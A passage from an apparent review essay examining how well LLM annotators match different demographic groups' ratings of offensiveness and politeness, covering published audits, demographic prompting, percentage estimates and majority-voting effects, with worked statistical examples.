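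This first regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (0 means that the predictors explain nothing and 1 that they explain everything). A second regression added four things:

- how widely the annotators' labels for the text were spread, as a measure of difficulty
- how high the annotator's label ranked among all the labels for that text, as a measure of sensitivity
- how close the annotator's label was to the average of their own gender and ethnic group
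- the offensiveness label itself

The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213, and Alipour and colleagues conclude that such factors account for more of the variation in agreement than demographics do.

That is true of agreement with individuals, but it is weaker evidence about groups than it seems. When the labels for a text are widely spread, no single label can match many of them, so a measure of spread will always predict agreement well. And if Black annotators find comments more offensive than other annotators do, they will rank higher on sensitivity, so adjusting for sensitivity removes part of the group deviation the audit was meant to measure.

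The gap between groups can also be large when the pseudo-R² is low. Suppose that a model agrees with 60% of the labels from a group that makes up 85% of the annotators, and with 40% of the labels from everyone else. Despite this gap of 20 points, a regression on group membership would have a pseudo-R² of 0.015 by the usual formula (McFadden's), the same as the first regression. The actual gap was much smaller, which we can tell from the coefficients but not from the pseudo-R² alone.

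When the other factors were added, the gap for Black annotators widened for GPT-4o mini (the coefficient went from −0.071 to −0.118) and Solar (−0.073 to −0.177). For Gemini, it narrowed from −0.035 to −0.025 and was no longer statistically significant.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, by Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, measures the distance between ratings instead of exact matches. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the POPQUORN comments and emails, and compared each rating with those of three annotators. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators' by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, and Claude's by 0.19. On politeness, the differences were 0.14 and 0.15, respectively. Gender had no significant effect. Their regressions, unlike those of Pei and Jurgens, also account for some annotators being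 stricter than others.

These differences are about as large as those Pei and Jurgens estimated between the groups themselves, which were 0.29 points on offensiveness and 0.13 on politeness. We would expect differences like these from a model that ignores the groups and usually rates texts lower than people do. For example, if such a model gives a comment a 2, while white annotators average 2.5 and Black annotators average 2.8, the model is 0.3 points further from the Black average.

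Schäfer and colleagues also found that, for offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. Over 40 years that adds up to about 0.4 points, which is more than the gap for race, although the 0.01 is rounded and the total could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. On politeness, the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from annotators who hadn't finished high school than from those with more education. But only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings in the sample came from people without a high school diploma, so this result probably depends on a few people. Together, the demographic characteristics explained little of the variation in distance, and Schäfer and colleagues describe the effects as small compared with the scale.

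They also tried to find each model's default perspective by checking which descriptions of an annotator changed its ratings least. Describing the annotator as male changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.18 points on average, compared with 0.20 for "female" and 0.29 for "non-binary". But irrelevant details, such as a house number or a zodiac sign, sometimes changed the ratings even more, so a small change is weak evidence that a description matches the model's default.

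### The case that under-representation is a minor concern

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, by Brown, Atreja and colleagues, reaches the most reassuring conclusion. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four tasks: rating offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and toxicity in NLPositionality and in a set of Wikipedia comments. Each model labelled each text under three differently worded prompts, giving 75,223 labels in total. They then used logistic regressions to predict whether a model's label matched an individual annotator's, based on the annotator's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much people disagreed about the text.

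Brown and colleagues base their case on the size and direction of the differences. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group rather than another were all between 0.46 and 0.55. These figures appear to be regression coefficients converted to a scale on which 0.5 means equal agreement. At 0.55, a model that matched half of one group's labels would match 55% of the other's.

The group the models agreed with more also changed with the dataset. The models matched white annotators more often on both POPQUORN tasks, but non-white annotators more often on NLPositionality. Within a dataset, three models from different companies nearly always agreed more with the same group. If the models themselves favoured white people, they should match white annotators more often in every dataset. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the annotators recruited for each dataset,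 or to the task.

Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor of how well models agreed with them. Models did worse on the texts that people disagreed about. Leaving this predictor out barely changed the estimates for the groups, so including it wasn't hiding a demographic effect.

Brown and colleagues also argue that if the differences between groups are already small, telling a model to answer as a member of a group offers little benefit and risks producing stereotypes. Using LLMs also spares human annotators from reading hateful and toxic posts. They conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern for researchers who use LLMs to label texts. They add that other models, datasets or languages might give different results, and that safety training by the models' developers may partly explain what they found.

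Brown and colleagues' estimates are very close to those of Alipour and colleagues. If we convert Alipour and colleagues' coefficients for GPT-4o mini in their first regression to the scale where 0.5 means equal agreement, we get 0.48 for Black annotators and 0.46 for Asian annotators. Both studies found small differences in how often a model exactly matches individuals. Alipour and colleagues stress that the gap for Black annotators persists across datasets, whereas Brown and colleagues stress that all the gaps are small.

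### What exact agreement can't show

Even when the gap in exact agreement is small, the groups can judge texts differently, and the model's labels can suit one group better than the other. Suppose a model labels 100 comments, and group B finds every one of them 20 percentage points more offensive than group A does.

| | Model's label | A saying "offensive" | B saying "offensive" | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
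|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 comments | not offensive | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 50 comments | offensive | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| All 100 | | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The model matches 70% of the labels from each group, so a regression on exact agreement would find no difference at all. When the model labels a comment "not offensive", B's greater sensitivity lowers its agreement with the model. When the label is "offensive", it raises it by the same amount. If B's rate is d points above A's on every comment, and the model labels a share q of the comments offensive, the gap in agreement is

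$$\text{agreement with } B - \text{agreement with } A = d\,(2q-1)$$

If d is 20 points, the gap is only 5 points when the model calls 62.5% of comments offensive, and −5 points when it calls 37.5% offensive. The largest difference that Brown and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a group deviation several times as large. The same formula shows that the favoured group could differ between two datasets, even with the same model and groups, if the model labels most texts offensive in one dataset and inoffensive in the other.

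Exact agreement can also differ between groups whose average judgement is the same. If everyone in group A rates a comment 3 out of 5, while half of group B rates it 2 and the other half 4, both groups average 3, but a model that answers 3 agrees with all of A and none of B. Like the distance that Baan and colleagues use, exact agreement also doesn't account for the order of the ratings.

The findings of Brown and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, that in their four datasets a person picked at random from one group was about as likely to share the model's label as a person picked from another. This is useful to someone who wants to know how often individuals will disagree with a label, but it doesn't tell a social scientist whether the labels give the right rate of offensive posts from B's point of view. In the table, the model calls 50% of the comments offensive, while the average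 member of B would say 60%.

### Differences in data and grouping

The audits also differ in their texts and in how they divided up the annotators.

| | Models compared with groups | Data | Measure | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | DICES-350 | correlation with group averages, checked against random groups of equal size | no detectable difference |
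| Alipour and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Solar 10.7B | five datasets | correlation with group averages, and exact agreement | better fit with white than Black annotators in all five (correlation) |
| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | POPQUORN | distance from individual ratings | 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | four datasets, three with race | exact agreement | white annotators favoured in two, non-white in one |

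All three audits that used POPQUORN found a better fit with white annotators, by three different measures. Findings about race conflict mainly on NLPositionality, where Alipour and colleagues found a much lower correlation with Black annotators and Brown and colleagues found slightly more agreement with non-white ones.

Part of the explanation is that Brown and colleagues combined everyone who wasn't white into one category. In the version of NLPositionality that Alipour and colleagues used, Asian annotators supplied almost three times as many ratings as Black annotators, so a combined category would mostly reflect the Asian ratings. GPT-4o mini's correlation with Asian annotators was 0.65, practically the same as the 0.66 for white annotators. The two audits also kept different annotators, 1,082 in one and 412 in the other. Finally, Brown and colleagues asked the models whether posts were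 "toxic", while the annotators had judged the narrower category of hate speech.

A combined category can even hide differences between people completely. In the POPQUORN politeness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues analysed, Black annotators rated emails about 0.11 points above the overall average on the five-point scale, and Asian annotators rated them about 0.11 points below it. A combined group with equal numbers of each would have no deviation from the average.

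Alipour and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both left out age. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that, among the groups it examined in POPQUORN, age groups differ most on both offensiveness and politeness, which fits the effect of age that Schäfer and colleagues found. The 2026 paper also reports a significant difference between men's and women's offensiveness ratings in a sample of 1,000, whereas Pei and Jurgens found none in the full data. The human differences that a model is supposed to reproduce can therefore depend on which ratings a study uses.

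### Audits from 2026

More recent audits haven't settled this question, partly because many use small or older models. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, none with more than 8 billion parameters, on four content moderation datasets. It focused on "ghost predictions", where a model predicts a label that none of a text's annotators chose. The larger models were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones.

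To compare models with people, Lai and colleagues computed a score for how poorly a model's prediction fitted each human label. They summarised each annotator by the quartiles of these scores, and each model by the quartiles for its ghost predictions. They report that models are consistently misaligned with particular demographic groups, and suggest that the training data causes this. But they compared the summaries by cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between the three quartiles. An annotator whose scores are all twice as high as the model's would count as a perfect match. The method also does not test whether the model and the group gave similar ratings to the same text, so it provides little evidence about per-group calibration.

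*From Fallback to Frontline* covers newer models, including GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. Unlike the four audits above, it names a group in the prompt and asks the model what percentage of that group would object to a text. On DICES-350, the open model GPT-OSS 120B generally made larger errors for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the US population, and larger errors for Black than for white annotators. DICES-350 has almost the same number of Black and white annotators, so noisier averages probably don't explain the difference between those two groups.

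The paper also tests whether a model can predict which texts two groups will rate differently, a test GPT-4 failed in 2024. It uses 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people. The score is the correlation, across comments, between the difference in the model's estimates for two groups and the difference in those groups' actual ratings. A model that gives good estimates but ignores the group would score about zero.

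For women and men, GPT-5.1 reached a correlation of 0.34 with its reasoning effort set to medium. People reached 0.27 when they guessed the percentages for their own gender and 0.35 when they guessed for the other gender. None of the differences between models and people guessing about their own gender was statistically significant. So some newer models can predict which comments divide women and men about as well as people can, though a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

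When predicting the differences between men and non-binary people, people guessing about their own group reached 0.31. Most models did worse. GPT-5.1 reached 0.08 when set to reason at length, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B reached 0.07. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human result. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, but those differences were very small. Their standard deviation was only about 3 percentage points, less than the sampling error that groups of 50 would normally produce.

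## Does telling the model whose judgement to give help?

Demographic prompting means telling a model to judge a text as a member of a named group would. It takes only a line or two in the prompt and needs no new human labels. It often changes the model's answers without bringing them closer to the group's. With models trained to follow instructions, it tends to move answers about offensiveness further from Black annotators' judgements. Asking a model what percentage of a group would object works better, and can be more accurate than people's own guesses. Most of that accuracy probably comes from interpreting the text well, and little from capturing how the group differs.

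In a typical prompt from *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked how a white, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree would rate the toxicity of a comment. The prompt listed five possible answers, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

### Reading a label distribution from one answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Occhipinti and colleagues use these probabilities to get a whole label distribution from a single question. Their prompt shows a text, asks how offensive it is, lists five options from (A) to (E), and ends just after an opening bracket, so that the next token should be one of the five letters. If $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of the letter for option k, the model's share for that option is

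$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the five shares add up to 1. This changes the shares little, because the five letters already had at least 96.7% of the probability in every model.

Occhipinti and colleagues named a group by putting a profile such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" before the question. The table shows how this affected Llama 70B's answer for the POPQUORN comment that four men and four women had rated.

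| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.47 |
| Llama, "man" | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| The four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Llama, "woman" | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.20 |
| The four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

The similarity score based on earth mover's distance (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.76 to 0.91 for the men. For the women it rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the profile led the model to put weight on the lowest rating, which two of the women had chosen. But the model's mean rating moved further from the women's mean, from about one point above it to 1.3 points below it, so whether the profile helped with the women depends on whether the goal is to match their distribution or their mean.

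### Mixed results for individual annotators

Studies before 2026 found mixed results. Beck and colleagues tested 17 models on seven datasets. Adding annotator profiles to the prompt changed more than 80% of the labels in the most extreme case and raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, but paraphrasing the instruction also changed up to 35% of the labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found modest gains in predicting individual ratings, which varied by model and dataset. GPT-4 became better at predicting who would find a text ironic and slightly worse at predicting toxicity ratings. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' predictions with group means in POPQUORN. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' offensiveness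 ratings and made no difference to GPT-4, but it made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings.

Some of the gains that Beck and colleagues found occurred with profiles that did not describe the actual annotators. Only two of their datasets recorded annotators' demographics, so they borrowed profiles from one of those two for the other five. Accuracy still improved on several of the five, with one model's rising from 58% to 64% on a set of comments on news articles. Beck and colleagues had each model label a text under five profiles and took a majority vote, which may have cancelled some errors regardless of what the profiles contained.

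Hu and Collier also measured how much a profile could help in principle. They used regressions to predict individual ratings in ten tasks from the details each dataset recorded about its annotators, such as age, gender and sometimes political attitudes. These details never explained more than 10.6% of the variation, and in POPQUORN they explained 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness. In a survey on the 2012 US election, similar details explained 72% of the variation in how people voted. On a range of questions from that survey, the best model with profiles captured about 81% of what a regression could explain. When a regression could explain less than 10%, the model often captured almost nothing.

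This limit matters much less for predicting group averages than for predicting individuals. Suppose that 60% of a group calls a comment offensive and a model predicts 50%. Correcting the prediction to 60% lowers the expected squared error for one member only from 0.25 to 0.24, because most of the error comes from disagreement within the group. For the average of 25 members, the same correction lowers the expected squared error from about 0.020 to 0.010. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that earlier studies underestimated demographic prompting partly because they scored it on individuals.

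Wang and colleagues prompted nine models to predict ratings in DICES, POPQUORN and the international dataset D3CODE. Adding the annotator's profile to the prompt left accuracy for individual annotators at about 59%. Mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for all annotators pooled.

However, part of this gain could come from any profile, even a wrong one. The models answered yes or no for each annotator, and Wang and colleagues averaged the answers. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same answer for everyone, so its estimate of the group's rate is close to 0 or 1. Profiles make some answers differ, so the average falls in between. If 40% of people find a comment offensive, a model that answers "no" for everyone has a squared error of 0.16. If irrelevant details turned a random fifth of those answers into "yes", the error would drop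 to 0.04. Swapping profiles between annotators would show how much of the gain depends on using the right one.

Adding more demographic details to the prompt doesn't reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement with annotators was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with the full profile. This pattern is partly due to selection. With eight attributes, there are 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single score.

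This objection applies less to their POPQUORN results, where the prompt without a profile usually did better than even the best of many combinations. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement (a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level) from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, only two models improved with any profile, and race was the attribute that helped.

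### Twenty-three models, group by group

Occhipinti and colleagues asked which groups gain from demographic prompting and which lose. They tested 11 base models, trained only to predict text, and 12 instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. The models came from five families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven of the instruction-tuned models were versions of the 11 base models, so the researchers could compare each pair to see the effect of the further training.

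The tasks were offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and how intimate a Twitter post is. After dropping groups with very few annotators, including Hispanic and non-binary people, Occhipinti and colleagues had 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people. Each profile named one or two of four attributes: gender, age, race and education. For every text and group, they scored the model's distribution against the group's ratings twice, once with the profile and once without. The effect of the profile is the difference:

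$$\Delta s = s(\text{with profile}) - s(\text{without profile})$$

Without a profile, the models tended to match white, college-educated annotators more closely, by varying amounts. Their similarity to white annotators exceeded their similarity to Black annotators by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 means that about 19% of the model's probability would have to move one step further to match Black annotators than to match white ones. Gender made almost no difference. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

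These defaults were weaker on offensiveness. Nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to white than to Black annotators, by 0.023 on average across all 12. The default to college-educated annotators didn't hold, since 9 of the 12 were closest to people with a high school education or less.

Profiles increased similarity for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. The gain was larger, at 0.032, when Occhipinti and colleagues looked only at the most likely rating, so the base models' widely spread predictions don't explain it. Without profiles, though, instruction-tuned models were 0.077 ahead of base models, so a typical base model with a profile still fitted the groups worse than an instruction-tuned model without one.

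Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect was close to zero, but it differed by group:

| Group named in the profile | Effect on instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|
| White, men, college degree, high school or less | closer to the group |
| Black, Asian, women, graduate degree | further from the group |
| Black, all three tasks | −0.033 |
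| Black, offensiveness | −0.074 |
| Asian, offensiveness | −0.035 |
| Women, offensiveness | −0.035 |
| Black women, offensiveness | −0.087 |

A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Base models moved closer to every group, including Black annotators. On politeness, profiles harmed none of the groups that Occhipinti and colleagues call minorities. They use the term for groups that known model biases disadvantage, including women, who are not a small share of the annotators.

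Larger models fitted annotators better overall, but size had no relation to how much a profile helped. The correlation between the two was 0.016.

A second prompt, in which the model states its profile in an imaginary interview, made the results for instruction-tuned models worse. The average effect fell by 0.020, and the effect became negative for all 16 groups. For Black annotators, it fell only from −0.027 to −0.035 in this comparison. The harm to Black annotators therefore appears with both wordings, but the benefit to white annotators and men appears only with the first.

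### Comparing the shift with the group's real deviation

To find out why profiles did harm, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the group deviation with how far the profile moves the model's mean rating. If the profile made the model adjust correctly for how the group differs and changed nothing else, the two would be equal. The table gives both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one step on the five-point scale.

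| Task | Group | Group deviation | Shift, instruction-tuned | Shift, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| | Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| | Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Politeness | White | −0.001 | +0.051 | +0.054 |
| | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.022 |
| | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 | +0.047 |
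| | Men | +0.005 | +0.020 | +0.027 |
| | Women | +0.001 | +0.009 | +0.029 |

Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average, but the "Black" profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by about 50% more than that difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues call this a stereotype because the profile triggers an expectation that the group takes more offence, whether or not its members do.

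The evidence is stronger for women than for Black annotators because POPQUORN has about 125 women but only about 33 Black annotators for offensiveness. If people's personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 on this scale, the standard error of the group mean is about 0.026 for Black annotators and 0.013 for women. The true deviation for Black annotators could then easily be 0.080. For women, the gap between +0.003 and +0.039 is much harder to explain by chance.

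The drop in similarity wouldn't be enough to show a stereotype on its own. Suppose that without a profile the model's mean rating is too high by e for annotators in general, the group deviates by d, and the profile shifts the model by t. The model's error for the group is then

$$\text{before: } e - d \qquad\qquad \text{after: } e - d + t$$

A perfectly accurate shift (t = d) leaves an error of e. Instruction-tuned models already tended to rate comments as more offensive than people did, so e was positive. Black annotators' deviation, d, was also positive, so the two partly cancelled before the profile was added. Because d was 0.052, even a perfectly accurate shift would move the model's mean further from Black annotators' mean if e was above 0.026.

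The same equation explains how a profile can help without any knowledge of the group. On politeness, models without a profile gave an average rating of 0.38, while people gave 0.58. Nearly every profile raised the models' ratings and so helped, although only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction of the group's real deviation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's rating, the more the model's similarity fell (a correlation of −0.93). Base models' ratings started too high, and profiles mostly lowered them, which improved their scores.

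Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the shift a profile causes in the model's judgements doesn't reliably depend on which group the profile describes. Subtracting one group's shift from another's is a fairer test, because it removes any shift the two profiles share.

| Difference | People | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
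| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Black minus white, politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Asian minus white, politeness | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |

Base models reproduced the difference between Black and white annotators on offensiveness almost exactly, and instruction-tuned models came close to the difference between Asian and white annotators on politeness. But both kinds of model reversed the difference between Black and white annotators on politeness. Profiles draw on some real information about groups, but only human ratings can show which of the resulting differences to trust.

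### Asking for a percentage

*From Fallback to Frontline* asks the model what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would rate a comment as toxic, instead of giving the model an identity. People answered the same question. The paper treats the model's answers and the people's answers as estimates of the true percentage, which neither can observe.

It then splits the error of such estimates into parts. Let μ be the bias, meaning the average error over many estimates of the same number, V the variance of single estimates around their own average, and γ the correlation between the errors of two estimates once the bias is removed. The mean squared error of the average of k estimates is

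$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose people's guesses are too low by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and their errors correlate at 0.2. One guess is then typically off by 22 points and the average of five by 16, but even the average of thousands would be off by 13. Repeated answers from one model barely differ, so V is small, most of the error is bias, and averaging more answers reduces the error little. Combining models from different families reduced the error somewhat, though the combination was often still worse than the best single model.

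A single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's guess for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic, while some models overestimated it. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels (women's own ratings of the comment). That is useful when labels are scarce, but it isn't very precise, because on a comment that 70% of women would call toxic, the average of three to five labels is typically off by 20 to 26 points. The average of direct labels also keeps getting more accurate as more are collected, since it has no bias if the annotators are a random sample of the group.

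The paper divides bias into a wrong picture of who belongs to the group and a distortion in turning that picture into a number. If one lowers the estimate by 6 points and the other by 4, the squared bias is 100, compared with 52 if the two are squared separately and added. The paper argues that the two biases reinforce each other in people, who tend to know people like themselves and to assume that others think as they do. It argues that this link is weaker in models. This is an explanation rather than a measurement, because the paper observed only total errors. The errors partly fit it, since women were much worse at guessing men's judgements than men were.

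Changes to the prompt affected bias more than variance. Defining toxicity and each toxicity level generally reduced the errors of two open GPT models. Adding three example comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 worse.

Further training increased bias and reduced variance. For women, the base version of Gemma 3 12B had an average bias of 0.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the instruction-tuned version, but the base version's variance was about 33 times higher. Ministral 3 14B showed the same pattern, with a bias of 1.7 points before and 9.2 after. Overestimates on some comments cancel underestimates on others in these averages, so a low average bias doesn't mean that the base model was right about individual comments. With a single answer per comment, the instruction-tuned versions had the lower total error.

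On DICES-350, all 16 models' errors also grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But the observed rates also become noisier as groups shrink. DICES-350 has 45 Black and Latine annotators. If a dozen of them are women with college degrees, and a third of those call a conversation unsafe, the observed share has a standard error of about 14 points. Errors would therefore rise even if the models were equally good at every level. Noise can't be the only cause, because several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

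### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, turning this mode on often made estimates for non-binary people worse. Based on a selection of the written reasoning, the paper attributes this to "criterion drift", in which the model starts by estimating how many people would object and ends up applying its own definition of toxicity.

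One comment said that all men are trash. Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment doesn't target non-binary people, because they aren't men, and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did.

In the models examined, reasoning lowered the estimates, which helped only when they had been too high. On average, 63% of non-binary annotators called a comment toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's estimates averaged 79%, so lowering them reduced the error. Qwen3 32B's estimates averaged 61% and GPT-5.4 nano's 59%, so lowering them increased the error.

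Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that reasoning about the annotator's background helps. Their prompt has the model estimate how a broad population would see the text, consider how the annotator's background might change that, give the direction of the change, and then answer. Starting from a population estimate may keep the model from judging the text by a definition of offensiveness, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

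The conflict is also smaller than it looks. In their prompted models, reasoning about the annotator reduced the squared error for all annotators pooled from 0.132 to 0.128. For separate groups, the error was slightly higher with this reasoning (0.235) than with the profile alone (0.230). Their evidence that reasoning helps is therefore weakest for group estimates, the kind that *From Fallback to Frontline* examined.

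### Reading the text and knowing the group

One study found that naming a group can move a model's answers further from that group's judgements. The other found that models can estimate a group's judgement better than the group's own members can. Both findings can be true, because the studies asked models for different things and compared the answers with different baselines.

Occhipinti and colleagues required the model to match a group's whole distribution of ratings, while *From Fallback to Frontline* required only the share of the group that objects. A single share is easier to get right, and Llama's answer for the four women shows that a profile can help on one of these targets but not on the other.

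The form of the question also matters. A model asked to answer as one member of a group has to choose a rating, and instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one or two ratings. If 70% of a group would object to a comment, the model might correctly choose "offensive" but give it a probability of 0.97, which is 27 points above the true share. Asked for a percentage, the same model can answer 70%. But this overconfidence doesn't explain the harm to Black annotators. For 14 of the 16 groups, the effect of the profile had the same sign when Occhipinti and colleagues looked only at the most likely rating.

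The choice of comparison matters most. Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model with a profile to the same model without one, so their results measure only what the profile adds. *From Fallback to Frontline* mainly compares models with people, so a model's result reflects everything it has learned, including how offensive people in general find the text.

A model can predict a group's judgements fairly well from that general knowledge alone, because comments differ from each other far more than groups usually do. The share of women who objected was 2% for one comment and 98% for another. Suppose a model knew the average judgement of every comment perfectly but ignored the group, and the group typically deviated from the average by 8 points. On a comment that 80% of the group objects to, the model would be as accurate as the average of 25 labels from the group.

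Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they had models estimate the population's judgement of a text separately from the annotator's deviation. Adding the annotator's profile made the population estimate more accurate, even though the population's judgement is the same whoever the annotator is. Some of the benefit of demographic prompting therefore comes from a better reading of the text.

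Asking a model to predict how two groups will differ on the same text tests what it knows about the groups themselves. GPT-4 couldn't do this in 2024. *From Fallback to Frontline* reports a newer test, in which the best models predicted differences between women and men as well as people did, but most did worse on differences between men and non-binary people. People guessing about their own group got the direction of the latter difference right on 67.7% of comments. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters showed no sensitivity to group differences. Beyond a certain size, more parameters or more reasoning didn't reliably help. The correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and the real differences between women and men fell from 0.34 to 0.20 when it reasoned at greater length.

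The results for non-binary people are less certain than the others. The paper describes at least 50 direct ratings per comment from each group, but its appendix lists an average of only 15.2 from non-binary people. Noisy ratings lower the correlations of both people and models, so they don't explain why people did better. People may have done better partly because averaging several guesses removes some of their error. Each comment had about eight guesses from men and three or four from non-binary people.

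The small sample also casts doubt on the claim that women and non-binary people largely agree. The paper gives 0.032 as the spread of the differences between them. With 15 ratings per comment, sampling error alone would normally produce a standard deviation of around 10 points, so 0.032 is more likely to be a variance than a standard deviation. The standard deviation would then be about 18 points, which is large enough to include real disagreement.

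Neither study asked the same model both kinds of question about the same texts. A useful third prompt would ask what percentage of people in general would object. Subtracting that percentage from the model's estimate for a group gives the model's predicted group deviation for each text, which researchers could compare with the actual deviation.

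## Why do models lean toward the majority?

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned, and several stages of training could favour the majority's view. The best-established cause is mathematical. A model that has no information about who is judging scores best by predicting the average of everyone. Majority voting and later training can then turn a 60% majority into near certainty. The contribution of the training text is much less clear.

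### Who writes the text and who labels it

Language models learn first from web text, which developers filter for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter for GPT-3, which was meant to exclude text unlike mainstream news and Wikipedia. Among articles from US school newspapers, those by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds scored higher, although these traits explained only a small part of the variation in scores. *AboutMe* (2024) examined filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves. On one filter, people who worked in news, film or research scored higher than those in cleaning, hairdressing or property. These differences were several times larger than the gap in favour of authors in the Americas.

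Both studies describe whose text passes filtering. This filtering plausibly also shifts what a model rates as offensive, but that is conjecture. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models already matched white annotators better than Black annotators. This suggests that the gap begins before instruction tuning, though unequal numbers of ratings probably account for part of it.

Later stages of training use labels from recruited annotators, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises concerns about who they are. But recruiting a representative group helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, where 20% of group A and 70% of group B object to a comment, raising B's share of the annotators from 5% to 15% cuts the pooled prediction's error for B only from 47.5 to 42.5 points.

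### What majority voting deletes

When B makes up 15% of annotators, 27.5% of all annotators call that comment offensive. "Offensive" then wins about 13% of votes among five randomly chosen annotators, and about 7% of votes among nine. A model trained on the winning labels of many such comments will predict 13% or 7%, so its error for B will be 57 or 63 points, compared with 42.5 if it predicted the true average. Collecting more votes per comment makes the majority label more reliable but a worse guide to how many people object.

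*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups and pass this bias on to models. But when most of B, the smaller group, agrees with the overall majority, voting exaggerates B's view too.

### Squared error and log loss

Keeping every label avoids this problem, but a group-blind model still can't separate the groups. Let Y be a random annotator's label for a text, p the pooled label distribution and f the model's prediction. The first line below gives the expected squared error for a yes-or-no label, where p and f are the probabilities of "yes". The second gives the expected log loss for any number of labels:

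$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y)^2\bigr] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f_Y\bigr] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f)$$

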